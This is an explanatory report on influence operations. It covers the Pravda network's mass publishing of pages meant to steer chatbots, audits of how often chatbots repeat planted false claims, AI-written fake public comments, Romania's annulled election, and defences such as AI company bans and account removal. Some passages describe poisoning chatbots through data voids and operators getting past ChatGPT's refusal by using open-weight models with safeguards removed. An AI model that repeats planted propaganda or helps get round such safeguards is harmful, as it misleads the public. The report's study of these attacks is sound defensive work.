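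### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, is the main suspected case of planting pages to steer chatbots. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter out the network's pages. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

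Schroeder and colleagues conclude from the low traffic, poor design and duplicated articles that the network is mainly meant for programs that collect text for AI companies. This is plausible, but a contractor could also publish in bulk just to impress a client, as Doppelganger's contractor, the Social Design Agency, did. There is better evidence that the agency intended to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises 73 of its documents, which *Bloomberg* obtained. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with sites that resemble Wikipedia, and a German project of about 200,000 pages. At least three such sites went online before the hosting company blocked them.

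In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. One question was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

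A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

### Why the figures differ so much

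Much of the difference comes from the questions. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, The Independent's account of a 2024 NewsGuard audit, describes three kinds that NewsGuard has often used. A neutral question asks whether something happened, a leading question assumes it did, and a "malign actor" request openly asks for disinformation. NewsGuard gave DW separate figures for neutral and leading questions, which drew wrong answers about 16% of the time. An audit with equal numbers of all three kinds could therefore report 33% overall if about 67% of the malign requests succeeded. Those requests show whether a propagandist can get a chatbot to write disinformation, but not whether an ordinary user will be misled.

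The wording of the question matters too. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to a study by Alyukov and colleagues, shows that no chatbot cited a Pravda site when asked the neutral question "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing all its questions.

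Whether a chatbot cites Pravda sites depends most on the subject of the question. All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's very specific questions or to similar ones that Alyukov and colleagues wrote, for example about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only the propaganda.

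Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as alternatives. An invented event is a data void from the start because no honest reporter has covered it, so whoever invents it can publish the only pages about it. Their study is better evidence that the Pravda network hasn't changed chatbots' answers in general. Even that conclusion rests on only 13 questions, however many times the researchers repeated them.

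### Audits of chatbots in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test by NPR and NewsGuard that included no malicious requests. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

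The think tank Demos studied claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions that was created by Wagner Group founder Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller, who led the study, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the organisation's aims. Another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate, and 52% directly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The models cited the organisation's material through 437 different links, on sites that repeated one another. This repetition fakes agreement by making one source look like many to a chatbot. Miller also found that 98% of the pages checked let AI companies copy their text freely and treats this as a sign that the operation was designed that way, but many ordinary websites do the same.

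The highest rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers included a warning or named the Russian source. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude in 28% (about 20% of all its answers). When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

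| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some about obscure claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Miller, 2026 | Claims by one Russian organisation | Served its aims | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 recent stories, no malign requests | Did not clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |
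| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

These figures can't show whether chatbots are getting better, because every audit used different questions. Even NewsGuard's regular audits vary widely. In the *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of answers that repeated a false claim or declined to respond fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so most of the drop probably came from the new set of claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that by January 2026 they were repeating false claims more than 28% of the time.

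Live search has made chatbots more willing to answer questions about the news, but less accurate. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard attributes a rise in false answers from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025 to live search. But people who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, and NPR found that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than both.

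More coverage from reliable sources should help. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack and others found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Fact checks don't always solve the problem, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave false information about claims it had already published articles on.

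None of the audits measured how many people ask such questions. Google told NPR that the test queries were rare, and most of them probably were. If 1,000 people ask about an obscure village and 34% get a false answer with no warning, at most 340 people are misled. An operator can raise that number by spreading the story on social media first, so that people go to a chatbot to check it. All 15 stories in NPR's test had circulated on both websites and social media.

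## How do campaigns act on public institutions directly?

A company can stop a regulation without changing public opinion if it convinces the few people who will vote on the regulation that the public already opposes it. An air-quality board may have thirteen members, and two of them changing their minds can reverse a decision that affects millions of people. United Fruit concentrated on a few editors and officials for much the same reason, and the tobacco companies took their doubts about the science to Congress.

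Officials can also be easy to mislead about public opinion. They can rarely afford a poll on a minor regulation, so they go by letters, public comments and press coverage. Letters used to be a fair guide because writing one takes effort, as the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives the weight that a flood of letters deserves:

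odds that most people are opposed = earlier odds × P(flood if most are opposed) / P(flood if most are not)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that most people oppose a rule. Suppose also that a flood of letters arrives 60% of the time when most people are opposed and 5% of the time when they aren't. A flood should then raise the official's estimate to 92% (odds of 12 to 1). If lobbyists can buy letters, a flood might arrive 80% of the time when most people are opposed and 50% of the time when they aren't. The same letters should then raise the estimate only to 62% (odds of 1.6 to 1), but an official who doesn't know that letters can be bought will still estimate 92%.

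### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

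| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a broadband industry group | For repeal | 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million |
| Unknown, many with addresses outside the US | Against repeal | 1.6 million |

The industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Its contractors were supposed to offer people rewards, such as cheap children's films, and ask them to join the campaign. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data that hackers had stolen. Law & Crime describes a comment in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three contractors paid $4.4 million in penalties, and three more firms later paid $615,000, according to Insurance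 Journal (2023).

The FCC would almost certainly have repealed the rules without the fake comments. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules in 2015 and announced the repeal before the consultation began. In December 2017 the commission's three Republicans outvoted its two Democrats. Pai told senators in letters published by the FCC (2018) that the agency doesn't decide by counting comments and had not relied on any that merely stated a position. A regulator under suspicion has good reason to say this, but Vice found that the final rule cited no consumer comments, which fits his account. The numbers of fake comments for and against repeal were also almost equal.

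Industry documents show that the campaign's organisers wanted to make a decision Pai already favoured easier to defend by giving him "volume and intellectual cover". The fakes may also have made it easier to ignore genuine comments. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford picked out about 800,000 comments that were neither form letters nor obvious fakes and found that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, found no evidence that such comments had done widespread harm to federal rules. That conclusion is reasonable because federal agencies have to answer arguments but can ignore how many comments make them. However, the article's interviews with officials date from 2020, when fakes were easier to recognise. For example, only about 6% of the net neutrality comments were unique, and on nine occasions more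 than 75,000 arrived in the same second.

Language models had already begun to remove these clues. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to public health insurance in Idaho. The federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss later withdrew them. He concluded that such comments "cannot be distinguished from other comments by human inspection", according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020).

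### An air-quality vote in Southern California

Local boards are probably more vulnerable than federal agencies, because many of their members are elected politicians who care how many comments a proposal receives. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against new rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while a typical item attracts fewer than ten comments.

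The *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm that represents the local gas utility's parent company. GovTech carries the investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which claims more than the investigation establishes.

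It is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the newspaper could not tell how the campaign had used AI, and that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using it for this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency found the language and technical data suspicious but never concluded that the emails were AI-generated.

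No one knows how many of the supposed senders had agreed to write, either. Agency staff contacted 172 of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. If everyone who didn't reply had really sent an email, fewer than 2% of the emails were false, or about 350 out of 20,000. If the five who replied were typical, the figure is 60%, or 12,000. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine emails would mean that about 4% responded, which is possible.

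Klink boasted in a sponsored article that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was advertising his services. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Their opinion deserves more weight than his, though the emails were only one of many pressures on the board. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Open lobbying had already weakened and delayed them, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

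Board members gave other reasons, mentioning the cost to property owners and the strain on the electric grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' press release *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), directors from Orange County credited more than 250 people who they said had spoken against the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* also counted about 250 speakers, but some of them had supported the rules.

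A 6–6 tie would also have defeated the rules, so the emails changed the outcome only if they changed at least two of the seven opposing votes. They may have, but nobody can tell. In a second vote, the board agreed 7–4 to consider weaker rules, which suggests that some members objected to the details more than to the aim.

In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). By then, similar complaints had come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where a software firm paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, had sent at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports from lobbying records that the oil company Chevron gave the council about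 $150,000 during its campaign against the rule. The council would not say what the money was for. Agency staff recommended delaying the rule by a year and the council claimed victory, but nobody has shown that the letters led to the recommendation.

Campaigners for other causes can also use the method. New Mexico's environment department changed its public comment website after reports of fraudulent comments supporting air permits for a data centre, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

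### Letters to legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators could recognise letters written by AI. They asked students to write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used these to train GPT-3. They then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The response rates did not clearly differ on gun control, health and education, and the gap was about 4 points on the other three issues.

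Some of GPT-3's emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make such errors, so the remaining gap in reply rates between AI-written and human-written emails has probably closed. But Kreps and Kriner measured only replies, and answering a fake email wastes an office's time without necessarily changing the legislator's vote.

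Other experiments suggest that messages from real constituents do change votes. In 2015 Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported on a Michigan campaign in which constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators about a bill against school bullying. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen legislators the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than the others did.

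If legislators respond to real letters and can't recognise fake ones, fake letters should change some votes. This is an inference, because neither group of researchers tested fake letters on a real vote, which would have meant deceiving a legislature about a law. The effect would also depend on the issue. Fake letters would probably have more influence on a school bullying bill, which has few organised opponents, than on abortion or guns, where legislators already have firm positions and party leaders expect them to keep to them.

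The broadband campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Congress was not voting on the FCC's repeal in 2017, so the letters could at most have discouraged members from opposing it.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina uncovered a more recent case by accident when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. Takemura reports that CiviClick had been involved in producing the emails. Writing back can expose a campaign that uses the names and addresses of real people, but it would not expose an invented constituent whose email account is run by a chatbot, because the chatbot would answer.

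### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, evidence of an influence operation led a court to cancel a national election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the presidential vote of 24 November 2024 with 22.9%. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second and qualified for the run-off against him. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis published secret intelligence files about the campaign. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

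According to the files, about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until then. One man had paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The files also listed more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election computers but gave no evidence that anyone had altered the count.

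This is fairly good evidence of a coordinated campaign with hidden funding, but much weaker evidence that Russia was responsible, because the files mostly described similarities to Russian operations in other countries. Later that December, the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns in the files. The party said it had not meant to help Georgescu.

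In Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe legal body casts doubt Romanian election annulment* (2025), Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, argued that the files contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference or of credible links between Georgescu and Russia. His criticism of the files is fair, but the court could still have been right, because its ruling relied mainly on undeclared funding and unequal treatment of candidates online. According to Nitu's *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026), Dan, now president, has also said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment.

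The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published general standards for cancelling elections in January 2025. It said that courts should cancel elections only in very exceptional circumstances, should rarely do so on their own initiative, as Romania's court did, and should not rely on secret intelligence alone. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH concluded in *Venice Commission* that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. That may be right, but it is the group's own application of the report. The commission was not ruling on the Romanian case, according to the Council of Europe's notice on the report, *Conditions and legal standards*.

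The outcome of such a ruling depends heavily on the test. One test, which *Conditions and legal standards* quotes from the commission's code of good practice, is whether irregularities "may have affected the outcome". Romania's election easily meets that test. Only about 2,700 votes, or 0.03% of the total, separated Lasconi from Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, who came third and missed the run-off. Even a weak campaign could have decided which of them advanced. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* describes stricter tests from the report. The election's integrity must be "irremediably affected", and annulling it must do less harm than accepting a flawed result. It is much harder to say whether Romania's election met those tests.

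Georgescu's own place in the run-off was safer, because he finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu. The TikTok campaign would have needed to win him about one in six of his votes to get him into the run-off, assuming the people it persuaded would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for minor candidates. If it reached 5 million people who were not already supporters, it would have had to persuade 7% of them. That is several times the effect of a typical American campaign advertisement in a survey. But Romanians had 14 candidates to choose from and many had weak party loyalties, so they may have been easier to persuade. Nobody can tell whether the campaign persuaded enough of them without comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the videos.

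The court confirmed the result on 2 December and annulled it four days later, and the main new development in between was the publication of the files. Without evidence of a campaign, the run-off would almost certainly have gone ahead. This puts the case in the top category of the Breakout Scale, but the operation did not get Georgescu elected. In March 2025 election officials barred him from the new election, and Dan won it in May. The operation was much more successful if its aim was to discredit Romanian elections.

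### Doubts about an election

An influence operation can damage trust in an election without changing any votes if people believe that it changed many. On the eve of the 2018 US midterms, a website in the name of the Internet Research Agency announced that the agency controlled the voting and counting systems. As evidence, it offered a list of about 100 Instagram accounts. Making such a claim takes almost no effort, and ordinary voters have no way to check it. When officials or journalists exaggerate an operation, they help spread the belief that it succeeded.

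In 2020 Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published experiments in which Americans read about foreign countries intervening in a US election. Participants lost more faith in democracy when the foreign country had helped the other party than when it had helped their own. Even mild intervention, such as a public endorsement, divided them along party lines. If a government announces that a foreign country helped one candidate, the candidate's opponents may therefore doubt the election result, and supporters may not believe the announcement.

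General warnings about disinformation can also do harm. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in 2024 that alarming, indiscriminate warnings made Americans less satisfied with democracy and more willing to restrict what people may publish. In a study published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them recognise fakes.

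All three papers used surveys in which people usually read one short text and answered questions right afterwards, so the results can't show how years of such news affect trust. They are a reason for governments to give an operation's size, including its likely audience, when they disclose it, but not a reason to keep quiet about operations. If officials hide a real campaign and it comes out later, trust could suffer even more.

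Two years after Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled, there was still no official report explaining the decision, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) says that, without clear evidence, each side has found its own arguments. In November 2026 the nationalist opposition party AUR published its own report of more than 400 pages, accusing the Constitutional Court, the intelligence services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, says the decision drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*), which may be true but isn't a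 reason to annul an election.

The anger extends beyond Georgescu's supporters. Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, marked the second anniversary of the annulment by writing that darkness had fallen over democracy and the country (Dobran, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*).

The effect on voting is less obvious. The Venice Commission had warned that cancelling elections could lead to mistrust and lower turnout, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). But first-round turnout was about 53% in both November 2024 and May 2025, and it rose to nearly 65% in the run-off. AUR's leader, George Simion, who had condemned the annulment, won 41% in the first round in May. He and Georgescu had together won 36.8% in November, so the nationalist vote grew by about 4 points. Some of the increase may have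 been a protest against the annulment, but Simion also had six more months to campaign, and several other candidates had changed.

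## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

AI companies can ban an operation's staff, platforms can delete its accounts, and governments can punish the firms that supply it. People share misleading posts less often when notes are attached to them, and advance warnings help people recognise manipulation. But researchers have hardly ever measured whether a defence against a covert operation changed what the public believed or how it voted, and several of the stronger defences can also silence real people.

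### Bans by AI companies

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The total includes scammers and hackers as well as influence operations. A ban takes away a tool that operators have built into their work. Their past requests can also expose the rest of the operation, as happened with the Burke Institute.

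A determined operator can carry on without a tool that blocks them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran on their own computers.

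The campaign found almost no audience. The YouTube videos that OpenAI traced each had fewer than ten views, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. ChatGPT's refusal probably doesn't explain this, because many campaigns that did use ChatGPT fared just as badly.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found evidence that CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, runs its own versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. The model is small enough to run on a good home computer, and Meta can't revoke access to it. A ban by a Western AI company would not have stopped CopyCop from writing for the more than 300 websites it set up in 2025. Bans probably work best against people with little money or technical skill, like the lone operator in Bangladesh.

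### Finding and removing accounts

Platforms find coordinated accounts partly by measuring how similarly they behave. Suppose 10,000 posts about an election are circulating and two accounts each repost 50 of them. If both chose at random, they would have an average of 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 reposts in common. An overlap of 20 is very unlikely to be chance, but the accounts may not be coordinated, since members of the same party often share the same posts. Investigators therefore look for other signs too, such as accounts being created in batches or reposting within seconds of one another. Meta says in its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* that it judges networks by their behaviour, not by what they post.

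The software used to control an account can also reveal that it is part of an influence operation. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, examined the programs that influence operations used to control Twitter accounts. Several campaigns shared the same commercial posting service. Some gaming apps used their players' accounts to promote posts without permission, so deleting every account involved would have punished some victims. Adding data on these programs improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since withdrawn the data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check the platform's work.

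Even accurate software can flag more genuine accounts than covert ones when covert accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are covert, and its software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90,000 covert accounts and 999,000 genuine ones. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, it could flag only about one genuine account in 10,000.

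Operators can also use the removal system against their critics. According to the Chinese user's reports, operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this, but X had restricted his account, and a search for his name returned impostor accounts.

Deleting the most active accounts may achieve less than expected. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identified 178 coordinated accounts that together reposted misleading posts 237 times. Only 31 of them did so more than once, and removing those 31 would have prevented 90 of the reposts, or 38%. The other 147 each shared one misleading post, as many ordinary users do. In the paper's simulation, targeted removal worked well only if the platform already knew which posts were misleading.

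Removed networks often come back. TikTok (2024) reported in one month that it had removed 9,743 accounts belonging to previously disrupted networks that were trying to return. Returning is cheap:

yearly cost of accounts = accounts needed × price of each × 365 / days each one survives

Anton Dek and colleagues at Cambridge University tracked the price of getting a fake account through a platform's text-message check. In the year to July 2025, it averaged $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. An operator who needs 1,000 live accounts, each lasting 30 days, would pay about $3,200 a year in the United States and $60,000 in Japan. If the platform found the American accounts within three days, the annual cost would rise to about $32,000, which a state could easily afford. Losing an established audience is a bigger setback for the operator, because a replacement account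 starts with no followers.

### Sanctions and arrests

The EEAS wants to put more pressure on the people and companies behind the accounts. Its "deterrence playbook" divides an operation into stages, from financing to publication, and matches each stage with tools such as sanctions, criminal investigations and platform rules. EU sanctions can freeze assets, ban travel and stop European companies from providing services such as web hosting. All member states have to agree on each name. By March 2026 the EU had listed more than 200 people and organisations for foreign information manipulation.

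Sanctions have not stopped some of the main operators. The EU has listed the Social Design Agency, yet in 2025 one group of its websites still published about 15 articles a week. The EU has also listed John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs CopyCop's sites, but Storm-1516, the wider operation that includes CopyCop, reached one of its larger audiences in October 2026. A Kremlin contractor in Moscow has little to lose in Europe. Sanctions should be a stronger deterrent to a French advertising agency or a company that rents out servers, since these businesses have European bank accounts and their staff can go to prison.

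Police have also acted against suppliers of fake accounts. In 2025, in a European operation called SIMCARTEL, they arrested seven people and broke up a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts. This should have raised the price of such accounts, at least for a while, but the EEAS gives no figures on whether influence operations shrank as a result.

### Warnings, labels and notes

People can also learn to recognise manipulation before they meet it, which researchers call prebunking. In a field experiment reported in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers which technique a headline used. More than 22,000 people answered, and those who had seen a video were right about 5 percentage points more often than those who had not.

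A 2025 study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues found a much larger effect on Instagram. A 19-second video improved recognition of emotional manipulation by 21 points, and the researchers still detected an effect five months later. The video reached more than 375,000 people, but only about 800 took the quiz that tested recognition, and they may have paid more attention to the video than most viewers. In other experiments, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefits of texts and videos could last a month, and that reminders helped.

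People who can recognise a manipulation technique may still be taken in by an influence operation. A fake local news site can publish calm, accurate articles, and the videos wouldn't help anyone see who runs it. Such lessons can also backfire, as warnings about deepfakes did. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that several common measures, including fact-checks and media literacy advice, reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

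Warning labels from fact-checkers work on the specific posts they are attached to. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 survey experiments with more than 14,000 Americans and found that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. People who distrusted fact-checkers also responded, though less strongly. The participants saw the labels in a survey and answered straight away, so the effects could be smaller in a real feed and fade over time.

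Labels that identify the source are more relevant to covert operations. In April 2023 Twitter stopped labelling state media, and NewsGuard found that engagement with a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose by 70% over the next 90 days. But Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended such accounts, which may explain most of the rise. X later began showing the country where an account is based, and *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts with false locations became less active. The people running them may have moved to new accounts or learned to disguise where they connect from.

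The best field evidence concerns X's Community Notes. Volunteers write a note on a misleading post, and X displays it only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it helpful. In a 2025 study of about 40,000 posts, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and views by 14%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 12% and 6%, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared. A note on the Storm-1516 video that had 857,000 views in a day would have had to appear within hours to make much difference. Most proposed notes never appear, often because volunteers on opposite sides can't agree.

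### Europe's rules on political advertising

The European Union has tried to limit the data that political advertisers can use. Under a regulation that took full effect on 10 October 2025, they may target people online with personal data only if all of the following are true:

- They collected the data directly from the person.
- The person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
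- They do not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions.

The same conditions apply to the algorithms that decide who sees an advertisement. Advertisers also may not use the data of anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to their own members and subscribers.

Most of what an American campaign does with Carol Jensen's data would be illegal under these rules, because the campaign buys her details from a vendor and predicts her politics. Cambridge Analytica's use of data from its participants' friends would also be illegal. But personality is not on the list of sensitive data, so a party could apparently still match advertisements to the personalities of people who had taken its own quiz and consented. It could also test many messages and show everyone the best one, which is often more effective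 than tailoring.

The regulation also requires every political advertisement to name who paid for it and describe any targeting, including any use of AI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertising services in the three months before a vote. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* says that a pilot version of a public database of online political advertisements opened in October 2026.

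Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Writing for Google, Kroeber-Riel argued in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (2024) that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably, and that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the requirements unworkable and objected especially to limits on targeting and delivery. These are fair complaints about a complicated law, but both companies also profit from personalised advertising and have reason to resist rules against it. The law was meant to increase transparency, but it led to the loss of a public archive when Google deleted seven years of records of European political advertisements, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's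 political ad ban* (2025).

The companies have not fully enforced their own bans. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a search by two Cypriot researchers for advertisements that named candidates or parties in their country's May 2026 election. They found at least 2,457 on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political advertising since 2019. Meta removed less than 1% of those on its platforms while they were running, and TikTok removed one advertisement in 220 days. One candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations. Five anonymous campaigns spread false claims about candidates and polls just before the vote.

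On Google, the researchers found only one advertiser that broke the ban, with 15 advertisements. Google verifies its advertisers' identities, whereas Meta asked advertisers whether an advertisement was political and did not check whether they were candidates. After the researchers met Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. The research took two people about a month each, so the companies could have found many more of these advertisements themselves.

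Liberties reports that paid political messages in Hungary became harder to trace after the bans. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had been one of Europe's biggest buyers of political advertising, and it lost the April 2026 election (UTS, 2026). The loss doesn't show that the bans hurt Fidesz, which had been in power for 16 years and had many other problems.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the end of political advertising helps the far right. In the three months before Germany's 2025 election, the far-right AfD accounted for less than 3% of the roughly €14 million spent on ads on the main platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD. Centrist parties have therefore lost a tool that the AfD hardly used, while algorithms still spread angry posts for free. The argument is plausible, but the loss was probably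 small, because in the 2020 American experiment, removing all political ads from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their votes.

The Digital Services Act, a broader EU law, applies to platforms rather than political advertisers. It bans advertisements targeted by profiling users with sensitive data, even if they consent, according to Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*. The largest platforms must also assess each year how people might use them for manipulation, and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. People outside a platform need such access to tell whether removals work, though it doesn't itself stop an operation.

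### American law and the free-speech objection

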